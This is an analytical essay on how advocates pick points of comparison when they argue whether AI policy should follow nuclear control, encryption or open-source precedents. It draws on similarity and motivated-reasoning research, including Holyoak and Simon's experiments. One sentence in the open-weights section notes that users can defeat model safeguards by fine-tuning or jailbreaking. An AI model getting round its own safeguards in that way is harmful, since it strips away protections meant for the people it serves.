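# How advocates choose the points of comparison when they argue over which precedent fits AI

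## The dispute and the three precedents

People who argue about how governments should treat artificial intelligence often cite a precedent, meaning an earlier technology and the way governments dealt with it, as a guide. Three precedents recur in the dispute over the most capable AI models. The control of nuclear technology is cited mostly by those who want tight limits, and the histories of encryption and the internet mostly by those who want AI left open. Any such comparison emphasizes some features of AI and omits others, and choosing different features can lead to a different policy.

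Advocates disagree over whether companies should publish the weights of their most powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants companies to keep them private. In remarks quoted in PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, he called the weights of a big model AI's equivalent of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. He argued that training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a company that publishes the weights removes that barrier for everyone else.

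Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* draws the opposite conclusion from encryption. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have encrypted communications but let the authorities read them using spare keys held by the government ("key escrow"). Criminals and hostile states were never going to choose it, and strong encryption without spare keys already existed and kept spreading. On this argument, rules that hold back American open models would likewise restrict defenders but not attackers.

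The facts in both arguments are correct. Fissile material is the hard part of making a bomb, large models do cost that much to train, and the Clipper Chip did fail. Yet the two recommendations contradict each other, so the disagreement must come from something other than these facts.

### Open weights and compute

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, counts a model's weights as widely available when the public can download them, from the internet or by other means. Such a model has "open weights". Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* explains that users can then alter the model and run it on their own or rented machines, which helps small firms adapt it to specialised jobs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and can watch how people use the model and cut off those who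 misuse it. A developer that publishes the weights loses both abilities, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that nobody can recall weights after release. It also notes that users can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it).

Compute means the specialised chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. Training a leading model uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, while running the finished model takes far fewer. This difference strengthens Hinton's argument, because a person who downloads the weights skips the expensive training.

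It also explains why compute matters so much to safety advocates, the loose group of people who want binding limits on the most capable AI because they think it could lead to catastrophe. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, so the chips might serve as a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments can monitor or restrict a technology. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but how well this works is disputed. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that controls on chip-making equipment still impose costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of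 usage among the top models in 2026. Usage is weak evidence, however, because it reflects price as well as quality and cannot show how far Chinese developers would have got with all the chips they wanted.

### The form of the argument

Stripped down, an argument from precedent runs like this:

1. AI shares features *a*, *b* and *c* with technology X.
2. Governments treated X in way G, and G worked well.
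3. So governments should treat AI in way G.

Sometimes the second step is a warning instead (G worked badly, so avoid it), as with the Clipper Chip. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty in either version. The argument also needs the premise, seldom stated, that *a*, *b* and *c* made G succeed or fail. For example, plutonium and a large model's weights are both costly to produce. This similarity supports Hinton's argument if nuclear control succeeded because plutonium is costly, but much less so if it succeeded because plutonium is a physical substance that inspectors can weigh and seal.

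A critic can therefore grant every similarity and still reject the conclusion by naming a difference that matters more. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, attacked the open-source precedent this way. Its supporters say that access to program code made software safer and should do the same for AI. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he calls that reasoning "obviously fallacious" and replies that nobody tried to prevent nuclear annihilation by handing out the weapons. He concedes, though, that the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk. His reply replaces the open-source precedent with a nuclear one, but it has the same form as the argument it attacks and relies on the same unstated premise.

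### What happened with nuclear technology, encryption and the internet

Nuclear control depends on fissile material being difficult to make. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large plants, which are hard to hide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the armed states to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that the material a country declares has not gone into weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s.

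Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued that AI needs an international agency on the scale of the IAEA, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The article rejects the comparison, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear precedent inflates hopes of stopping AI models from spreading. The comparison was still in use in 2026, when the hosts of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* discussed the non-proliferation treaty as a possible model for AI two or three years on.

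Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Software companies complained that they were losing sales abroad, and programmers challenged the rules in court, most famously in the *Bernstein* case. In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to milder export rules, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining limits, though some products still require a government review or report. An Atlantic Council article likens today's dispute over open models to that episode, arguing that in both, officials spot a misuse, treat the technology itself as the threat, and turn to prohibition too early.

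The US Defense Department paid for the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, and for the development of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. Private carriers took over the main US network in the mid-1990s. The federal government then chose light regulation, and in 1996 Congress shielded online services from most liability for what their users post. Advocates of open weights usually cite the part of this history about open software. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* attributes American leadership to Linux, Apache, OpenSSL and TCP/IP, which anyone could inspect and build on, and contrasts this with "government control and proprietary gatekeeping". Funding the network did not amount to controlling it, so the history supports R Street on that point. But the same history could also serve as a precedent for large public spending on AI.

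All three precedents, nuclear weapons, encryption and open-source software, were invoked in American politics within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic shut the models down altogether, and they stayed offline for 18 days. The Spectator Australia made the nuclear comparison in the title of an article, *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the export limits on encryption in the 1990s, argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns, though real cyber risks may eventually justify some regulation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry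 letter of 24 July, presented open weights as the successor to the open-source software that supports most of the internet.

### Which features, how much weight, what description

A dimension is a feature on which someone compares AI with a precedent, such as the scale of possible harm or the cost of copying. Dimension selection means deciding which dimensions to compare, how much weight to give each and how to describe each. A person can make any of these three choices without saying anything false.

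Advocates can choose which features to include in a comparison and which to leave out. Hinton's comparison includes the cost of making the thing but leaves out the cost of copying it, where weights and plutonium differ greatly. A second kilogram of plutonium takes about as much effort to make as the first, while a weights file can be copied for almost nothing. The Clipper comparison is based on who would obey the rule and leaves out how much harm one disobedient user could do.

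People can also agree on the features and weigh them differently. R Street concedes that open-weight models carry risks, but gives most weight to whether restricting access to one supplier's model controls the capability or only makes it less convenient to get. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not want a ban on open weights either. But in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he puts great weight on the danger that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence takes years.

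Description is the hardest of these moves to notice, because the advocate mentions the feature openly. Copying is again a good example. *Beyond the Binary* describes it as irreversible, since nobody can recall a released model, and this is a reason to hesitate before release. R Street describes how capabilities spread despite barriers. Within weeks of Anthropic restricting an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations, two security firms got comparable results from older, freely available models. Described this way, easy spread is a reason not to bother with barriers. Both descriptions can be true of the same technology, so an honest comparison would have to include both.

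### Whether the choice of analogy matters

The dispute is of practical interest because policymakers pay attention to analogies. The broadest evidence of this comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. They range from "brain" and "tool" to "critical strategic asset", a category that includes nuclear weapons. For most of them, Maas notes what the analogy brings to a policymaker's attention. For example, treating AI as a field of science suggests freedom to publish, while treating it as a weapon suggests worry about proliferation.

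Maas's clearest example of an effect on policy predates the AI debate. For more than a decade the US military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace" and treated it as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises his claim as rhetoric that "helped justify" the new command. The case supports little more than "helped", because intruders got into classified military networks in 2008, which gave the Pentagon a reason to reorganise whatever it called the internet. Maas is also careful about the size of such effects. He cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour law-and-order measures than people who read about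 it as a "virus", who were more likely to favour public-health measures, though a majority of the "virus" readers still chose law and order.

Another of Maas's cases is closer to open weights. Researchers who defended the free publication of AI work compared it with open science, or with computer security, where announcing a flaw usually helps the defenders because they can patch it. Maas objects that AI may exploit weaknesses in society, which can be very expensive or impossible to patch. The security comparison supports publication only because it leaves out the cost of repair.

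### Bias, advocacy or honest disagreement

Bias is one of several possible explanations when all the dimensions someone lists support the same conclusion. In motivated selection, the conclusion a person wants influences which dimensions they choose, whether or not they notice. In strategic selection, an advocate knows about the awkward features and deliberately omits them to persuade, as a barrister does. Other people have considered the omitted features and sincerely think they matter little, because they hold different beliefs about the facts or different values.

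The dispute over biology shows how easily honest disagreement could produce a one-sided list. Amodei worries that a capable model could help people make pandemic-level viruses from widely available materials. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text was never the main obstacle, and that would-be attackers still need hands-on skill, laboratories, materials and equipment. Someone who accepts Amodei's picture will naturally put catastrophic harm at the top of the comparison and find nuclear control instructive. Someone who accepts the Wilson Center's will think that dimension overblown and find encryption the better guide. Neither has to be cheating. (A wish could of course have shaped the belief about laboratories in the first place, which moves the question back a step without answering it.)

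All three explanations predict a one-sided list, so such a list is not enough to decide between them. A person's interests do not settle the matter either. After the July letter, critics accused Anthropic of trying to shield its closed-model business from competition, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports Amodei's denial. But the signatories also have interests. Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the computing time that people use to run open models, so if a commercial stake proved motivated selection, it would prove it on both sides.

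Better evidence would come from observing what makes advocates change their dimensions of comparison. If a person chooses different dimensions when the preferred verdict changes but the facts don't, that points to motivated selection. A difference between what people say in private and in public points to strategy. Sincere disagreement should stay the same before different audiences and lessen with new evidence on the disputed fact, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. Advocates may well do some of each, even within one speech.

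## Theory: why the choice of dimensions can decide the answer

Saying that AI is like nuclear technology conveys very little until the speaker explains in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about all statements of likeness in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). If two things count as similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything else, because any two things have something in common. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar.

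Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, which means that every pair of things shares the same number of properties. Imagine a world that contains only AI, plutonium and encryption. AI and plutonium share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. AI and encryption also share two. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) classes. Nobody cares about the property of "being either AI or plutonium", and Goodman accepts that it would be more to the point to count only important properties. But importance, he writes, is "a highly volatile matter" that varies with context and interest. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the colour and size of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going.

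Goodman adds that once someone specifies how two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary. "AI and plutonium are alike in being costly to produce" means only that both are costly to produce. The argument must then depend on what follows from that cost.

He reasons the same way about prediction. The future will be like the past in some way, but the points on a graph lie on countless curves, so whatever value comes next will continue one of them. Someone who predicts that controls on AI will follow the same course as controls on encryption has picked one of these curves and needs a reason for that choice.

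### Tversky's contrast model

Amos Tversky, a psychologist, wanted to predict how people judge similarity, and he wrote the choice of respects into a formula. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each object by a set of features and scores the similarity of *a* to *b* as

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here A is the set of features of *a*, and B the set of features of *b*. If *a* is AI and *b* is nuclear technology, the terms work like this:

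- f(A∩B) measures the features that both have, such as the possibility of catastrophe.
- f(A−B) measures the features that AI has and nuclear technology lacks, such as near-free copying.
- f(B−A) measures the features that nuclear technology has and AI lacks, such as radiation that a detector can pick up.

The function f assigns each feature a size, which Tversky calls its salience. Vivid or familiar features tend to be more salient. The non-negative weight θ sets how much shared features add to similarity, while α and β, also non-negative, set how much each kind of difference subtracts from it. Tversky lets α and β differ because similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. For example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

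Tversky offered the model as a description of how people judge, not as a rule for judging well. People know a great deal about a country or a piece of furniture, and Tversky notes that they first extract a short list of features that seem relevant to the task. The formula applies only to that list, so part of the selection of dimensions happens before the formula is used.

The weight people give to shared features and to differences depends on the question they are asked. Tversky asked 30 people whether West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal were the more similar pair, and asked another 30 which pair was more different. In the first group 67 percent chose the two Germanys, and in the second 70 percent did. Tversky's explanation is that well-known countries supply many shared features and many differences, and that people attend more to the shared features when they judge similarity. AI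 and nuclear weapons may well be such a pair. An audience could sincerely agree that AI is very like the bomb and, if a different speaker asked how the two differ, agree that it is very unlike the bomb.

Tversky also claimed that the other objects in a comparison change which features count. He asked people whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria. Sweden was chosen by 49 percent and Hungary by 36 percent. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 percent and Hungary rose to 60 percent. He explained this by suggesting that people sort the countries into groups, and that the features they use to form the groups then count for more. In the first set they pair Poland with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. Once Norway is included instead, it pairs with Sweden and Austria is left with Hungary.

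The evidence for this finding is weaker than its fame suggests. Norway also took votes from Sweden, as a second candidate from the same wing of a party takes votes from the first. In Tversky's figures, the two Scandinavian countries together got 40 percent, against 49 for Sweden alone in the other set, so vote-splitting could account for most of Sweden's 35-point fall. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated his experiments on faces and countries with larger samples and found an average shift of only 4.75 percent. When they had people rank the options, which removes vote-splitting, their combined results showed no reliable effect, although one of their four studies still did. So there is little reason to think that merely mentioning a third technology changes how closely AI seems to resemble nuclear weapons. Evers and Lakens did not test the formula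 itself or the result about the two Germanys.

### An example with eight features

An invented example shows how much freedom this leaves an advocate. Suppose AI has eight features that matter. It shares four with nuclear technology: possible catastrophic harm, a scarce physical input, a high cost of entry, and strategic value that states compete for. It shares the other four with encryption: nearly free copying, private firms in the lead, wide civilian use, and a claim to legal protection as speech. Real technologies don't divide this neatly, and the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

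Someone who counts all eight features gets a tie, but few speeches or opinion articles go through that many. There are 56 ways to list three of the eight, and every item on every list is true. Most of the chosen features favour nuclear technology in 28 of the lists and encryption in the other 28. Four lists contain only nuclear features and four contain only encryption features, so an advocate who uses one of these can appear to have found no evidence on the other side.

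An advocate can also keep all eight features and change the weight of one. Suppose each feature has a weight of 1, θ is 1 and α is 0.5. (The value of β has no effect yet, because neither precedent has a feature on the list that AI lacks.) Nuclear technology shares four features with AI and lacks four, so it scores 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. Encryption also scores 2. Now suppose the advocate thinks catastrophic harm matters twice as much as any other feature, and gives it a weight of 2. Nuclear technology shares this feature with AI, so its shared features add up to 5 and its score rises to 5 − 2 = 3. Encryption lacks it, so its missing features add up to 5 and its score falls to 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, half that of nuclear technology.

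Splitting a feature in two has the same effect as doubling its weight. If an advocate replaces "catastrophic harm" with "could start a war" and "could cause a mass-casualty accident", the list looks more thorough, but harm counts twice.

The choice of features has such a large effect here because the features divide evenly between the two precedents. If AI shared six of the eight with encryption and two with nuclear technology, only 6 of the 56 three-item lists would favour nuclear technology. If the split were seven to one, none would. The example doesn't show how AI's real features divide, which is an empirical question.

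### How a description changes the score

AI developers need scarce chips to train a model, but the finished model is a file. These two facts support different precedents. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists the digital form of AI's end products (weights, code and user interfaces) as one of the main differences between AI and nuclear technology.

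Suppose someone therefore replaces "scarce physical input" on the list with "the product is a file". AI now shares three features with nuclear technology and five with encryption. Nuclear technology also has a physical product, which AI lacks, so the last term of the formula now applies. With β at 0.5 as well, the nuclear score falls from 2 to 0 (3 − 2.5 − 0.5), while the encryption score rises from 2 to 3.5 (5 − 1.5). The facts about AI have not changed. The new feature also overlaps with near-free copying, since files cost almost nothing to copy, so encryption gets credit twice for roughly the same thing.

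*On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, traces this kind of problem to the features themselves. It argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define them independently of context. For example, a person who writes "scarce physical input" on both lists must already have decided that advanced chips are scarce in the way that plutonium is.

The level of detail in a description matters too. Vermeer compares four earlier technologies on the characteristics he considers most relevant to governing them, mostly with a yes or a no:

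| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"Dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military applications. The answers for genetic engineering describe the policies of the mid-1970s.

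Nuclear technology and encryption both get a "yes" for risk, although Vermeer writes elsewhere that the security risks of spreading encryption are probably smaller than those people now consider for AI. If "catastrophic harm" in the eight-feature example became "security risk", encryption would share that feature too and would lead by 3.5 to 2. The choice of date can also change which features match. Before the 1970s, the US Defense Department made and used encryption products, which had no meaningful commercial market. AI therefore shares "a lead held by private firms" with the encryption of 1995 but not with that of 1965.

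Vermeer sets out conditions under which each precedent for AI might be useful, rather than choosing one. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, then parts of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the internet is the better guide. For AI that is easy to develop but very dangerous, he points to genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s paused certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and he advises caution about copying the controls on encryption. This is helpful because anyone who wants the nuclear model has to argue that its conditions hold.

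He also acknowledges that his list is only a subset of the characteristics that could matter, chosen because each applies to one or more of his four examples. In a footnote he adds that the conditions for the nuclear model could describe automated vehicles equally well. Hardly anyone wants an international inspectorate for driverless cars, so a match on these features can't be enough to justify the nuclear model.

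### Purpose and the wish for a conclusion

Psychologists who study analogy regard purpose as a normal part of it. Holyoak and Thagard's *The Analogical Mind* (1997) describes three constraints on how people match one situation with another. Similarity favours matching things that resemble each other, such as one invasion with another. Structure favours consistent, one-to-one matches, so if Saddam Hussein corresponds to Hitler, Iraq should correspond to Germany. Purpose favours matches that serve the person's goal in drawing the analogy. These constraints act as pressures, and people compromise among them.

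Holyoak and Thagard built a computer model of the process. Each possible match supports the matches that are consistent with it and suppresses its rivals, and the network runs until it settles on a coherent set. Matches that serve the purpose get extra support from the beginning. If the point of the analogy is to show that Saddam Hussein is evil, for example, the match with Hitler starts with an advantage, which then spreads to the matches that go with it. (Holyoak and Dan Simon later ran experiments on whether a verdict can spread through a set of separate arguments in a similar way.)

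In January 1991, during the first two days of the Gulf War counterattack on Iraq, Holyoak and Barbara Spellman ran a test with a real political analogy. They asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to say who President Bush was. Some said Roosevelt, which matched the United States with itself, and others said Churchill, which matched the United States with Britain. In a second study, different students first read a short summary of the Second World War. All the summaries were accurate, but some gave more space to Churchill and Britain and others to Roosevelt and the United States. The students' answers tended to follow the emphasis. Many of them knew little about the war, which probably made them easier to guide than a specialist in arms control would be.

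A further experiment varied the purpose and kept the facts constant. Students read the plots of two soap operas and had to predict the next episode of one from an episode of the other. They mostly matched characters by their positions at work when that episode was about a boss stealing credit for an assistant's ideas, and by who was pursuing whom when it was about a seduction. The students then chose the best match for each character. They no longer had to think about the episode, but their earlier purpose still had a weaker influence on the matches. People can apparently keep giving weight to the dimensions that suited one question after the question has changed.

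These students had no reason to want a particular answer, but Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, deals with people who do. She proposes that someone who wants to reach a conclusion searches memory for beliefs and rules that support it, and sometimes combines them into new ones. For instance, people who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They don't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

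Kunda also argues that people try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence for it. Strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. This constraint has no effect in the eight-feature example, because people can put together a respectable list of true features for either precedent. It would matter a good deal if seven of the eight features favored the same precedent. If her account is right, motivated selection should be easiest where the real similarities are most evenly balanced, which is also where informed people are most likely to disagree in good faith.

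Kunda's theory explains how motivated selection could happen, but it doesn't show that a given advocate does it. She describes a criticism, influential in the 1970s, that the results of studies of motivated reasoning could also be explained without any motive. People might draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible.

### When purpose is a good reason to select

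Advocates in either camp could reply that it is sensible to select features to suit the purpose of the comparison, since a comparison that included everything would be useless. Nobody would call Goodman's pilot biased for ignoring the colour of the luggage, because colour has no effect on whether the plane can take off. An official who must choose between inspecting AI developers and leaving them alone also has good reason to ignore most of what is true about AI.

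The reply is correct, but "purpose" can mean two things. Kunda distinguishes the goal of being accurate, whatever the answer, from the goal of arriving at a particular answer. The pilot wants to know the weight of the luggage even if it is too heavy. A pilot who had already decided to take off, and so weighed only the light bags, would also be selecting by purpose. Someone who asks which kind of control would work on AI has the first pilot's goal, while someone who asks how to show that control would work has the second's.

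Both of them may end up with the same list, so judging the list requires a standard of relevance that doesn't refer to the conclusion.

### Testing a dimension by its causal role

The unstated premise of an argument from precedent suggests that a dimension belongs in the comparison if it helps explain why the governance of the precedent succeeded or failed. Other features may have been present without affecting the outcome. For example, Vermeer lists as a similarity that AI and the internet are both information technologies, but this does little to explain why light regulation of the internet turned out well. A better explanation is that the early internet posed no overt danger to human safety.

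Dependence on a scarce physical input is a relevant point of comparison. Vermeer reports that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, which governments can monitor. Knowledge was harder to contain, because a leaked secret couldn't be taken back and a determined research programme could reach the same result independently. He concludes that the nuclear model will be of limited use if AI has no comparable physical asset.

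The test also helps with the problem of description. Whether chips are a good counterpart to plutonium depends on why nuclear control worked. They are if it worked because governments could restrict what a country needed to get started. But inspectors can also look for plutonium in a finished weapon, and if control worked for that reason, the comparison is poor, because a trained model doesn't contain the chips that trained it. People who disagree about whether AI "has" a scarce input could therefore argue about how nuclear inspections worked, which they can check against the historical record.

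The high cost of entry cannot explain why countries that could have afforded nuclear weapons did not get them. By Vermeer's count, dozens of countries have been able to build or acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

Catastrophic harm is a relevant point of comparison if it covers how far governments agree about the harm as well as how large the harm might be. Vermeer argues that agreement about the danger drove nuclear governance, and that Hiroshima, Nagasaki, later weapons tests and accidents such as Chernobyl made the danger vivid to the public. He judged in 2024 that descriptions of catastrophe from AI lacked the same detail and rigour, and that speculative risks were unlikely to produce a strong consensus. Including agreement also excludes driverless cars, because no government regards them as a threat to its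 survival.

The features that AI shares with encryption mostly pass as well. Export controls failed to contain either knowledge of the algorithms or the software that used them, so ease of copying belongs in the comparison. Court cases based on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, weakened the government's power to enforce the controls, so the claim that the technology is a form of speech belongs too, at least for American policy. Civilian use mattered because banks, online shops and health services had come to need strong encryption, and some evidence supports the software companies' complaints about lost sales abroad.

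So the test removes fewer features than one might hope, but it can add some that are on neither camp's list. In 1979 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, began talking to academics about its worries about published encryption research. They agreed that some national security review was legitimate, and they agreed on its limits. Vermeer credits the early success of encryption governance to this agreement, and blames much of the later failure on its collapse after private firms felt excluded from the decisions. Whether the people who must obey a rule accept it is a political fact, and it isn't among the example's eight features.

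People can still disagree about why a policy worked, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without inspections to find out. They can also disagree about whether it worked at all. Vermeer thinks the controls on encryption very likely did limit its spread around the world, although motivated users got it anyway. That is a partial success for someone who wants to reduce casual misuse of AI, but a failure for someone who wants to stop a hostile government. An advocate could pick whichever goal or account of the causes leads to the preferred precedent, and would then be selecting an interpretation of the history instead of the features to compare.

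In some of the research Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. By analogy, advocates would have less room to adjust their account of why nuclear control worked if they committed to it before considering AI.

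## Experiments: does a preferred verdict change which analogy looks right?

In the 1990s the law on internet messages was unsettled, and people argued about it from precedent. Someone harmed by a message could sue for libel if the message was like a newspaper article, but not if it was like a telephone call. *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) used this question to test whether people's opinion of a precedent changes as they reach a verdict.

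They asked students to play a judge in an invented lawsuit. Quest, a struggling software company, was suing a shareholder named Jack Smith. Smith had written on an electronic bulletin board for investors that the company was deep in debt and its situation hopeless. Within days the share price fell 35 percent, creditors demanded their money, and Quest went bankrupt. It had been a month away from launching a promising new product. The two sides disagreed on six points:

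| Point | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The message was unfounded | It was accurate |
| Cause | The message ruined the company | Poor performance ruined it |
| Motive | Smith was a sore loser | He wanted to protect other investors |
| Company rule | He had to warn the managers first | The rule allowed what he did |
| Speech | The law should regulate the internet | Society needs free exchange on the internet |
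| Precedent | A bulletin board is like a newspaper | It is like a telephone system |

Each precedent came with a definition. A newspaper was a publication that distributes news, facts or opinions to broad audiences, and a telephone system was a network of connected lines that carries voice or data. A bulletin board has the broad audience that the first definition emphasizes and runs over the connected lines that the second emphasizes, so the students could find either precedent apt.

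### Ratings before and after the verdict

The students rated the arguments before they had heard of Quest, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each question concerned a different company or a general matter of policy. The students then spent a few minutes on an unrelated task, read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again.

Experiment 1 had 54 students, of whom 48 are in the main analysis. Those 48 split almost evenly, with 26 ruling for Quest and 22 for Smith. Yet three quarters of them chose one of the top two confidence levels on a five-point scale.

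At the start, students rated both analogies as mildly apt, with averages between 0.82 and 1.12 whichever side they later chose. The correlation between the two ratings was .28, so students who liked one analogy tended weakly to like the other. After the verdict, the correlation was −.65. Students who ruled for Quest now favoured the newspaper and rejected the telephone, and those who ruled for Smith did the opposite.

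Students' ratings on the other five points shifted in the same way. Holyoak and Simon scored every point by how far a student's ratings favoured Quest. Across all six points, the average score rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who eventually sided with Quest, and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who sided with Smith. This is a coherence shift, in which a person's judgments of separate arguments drift towards the verdict they are forming.

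Finding Quest's arguments convincing could explain why students ruled for Quest, but not why their views on separate points came to favour the same side. Whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether Smith's message ruined the company. Before the case, students who leaned towards Quest's view on one of these points tended to lean slightly against it on the other (a correlation of −.30). Afterwards the correlation was .53. Of the 15 possible pairs of points, 14 had a significant positive correlation by the end, compared with one at the start. If each student had weighed the six points separately, one would expect more mixed opinions, such as that Smith was right about the precedent but had ruined the company.

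Only one of the questions asked at the start predicted the verdict. Students who would later rule for Quest were more willing to have the law regulate the internet (an average of 1.96, compared with −1.09 for those who would rule for Smith). The two groups were equally keen on the free exchange of views online. There was almost no correlation (−.03) between their initial opinion of the two analogies and their verdict. So a general attitude to regulation came before the choice of precedent, at least for some of these students. The regulation question also predicted the verdict in Experiment 3. In Experiment 2, which was much smaller, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

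### How a slight leaning can spread

Holyoak and Simon explain the shift with a network like the one Holyoak and Thagard had used to model analogies. Each argument supports one verdict and suppresses the opposing argument, and the two verdicts suppress each other. The links work in both directions, so when a verdict gains a little support, all the arguments on its side gain support too, including those unrelated to the original gain.

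Holyoak and Simon simulated one student, who began with weak, unrelated opinions, the strongest of which was a slight dislike of internet regulation. Once the program connected the arguments to the verdicts, this dislike gave Smith's side a small advantage over Quest's. The simulated student ended up firmly favouring a verdict for Smith, accepting all his arguments and rejecting all of Quest's. The student had started out equally favourable to the newspaper and telephone analogies, but ended up rejecting the newspaper. The simulation shows only that such a process can produce the pattern, since Holyoak and Simon chose the links themselves.

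The psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people bring their opinions into line with a decision after making it. To find out whether the shift comes earlier, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the 54 students to put off their verdict because a respected colleague, Judge Brown, was about to decide a similar case. While they waited, the students gave a "preliminary leaning" and rated the arguments. They then learned that Judge Brown had fallen ill and they would have to decide alone. The ratings they gave while waiting had already shifted about as far as their final ratings did. Holyoak and Simon conclude that growing coherence guides the decision.

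This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because many of the students may have already reached a verdict when they rated the arguments. They wrote down their leaning just before the ratings, and 24 of the 30 stuck to it. Holyoak and Simon reply that six students changed sides later without any new information, so not everyone had made up their mind. But they left those six out of the main analysis.

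### When the experimenters push the verdict

In Experiment 1 the students chose their own verdicts, so some other difference between them could explain the results. In Experiment 3 the experimenters avoided this problem by influencing the verdict. Thirty-two students read that Smith was an honest watchdog whom people compared to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Another 32 read that he had a history of harming and libelling companies. Of those who read about the bad Smith, 78 percent ruled for Quest, compared with 28 percent of those who read about the good one.

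Smith's character is relevant to his motive, and perhaps to whether he should be believed, but it can't affect how closely a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. If the verdict people prefer changes how they judge separate arguments, the students who read the unfavorable description of Smith should still have come to prefer the newspaper analogy.

Their ratings differed in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. If Smith's character had no effect on the analogy, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 12 percent of the time. The result for speech was weaker still (28 percent). Smith's character clearly affected only the ratings of the points about truth, cause and the company rule. With 32 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. This was Holyoak and Simon's most direct test of whether pushing people towards a verdict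 changes which precedent looks right, and the result was inconclusive. They nonetheless write in their discussion that the bad Smith made students more supportive of regulating the internet.

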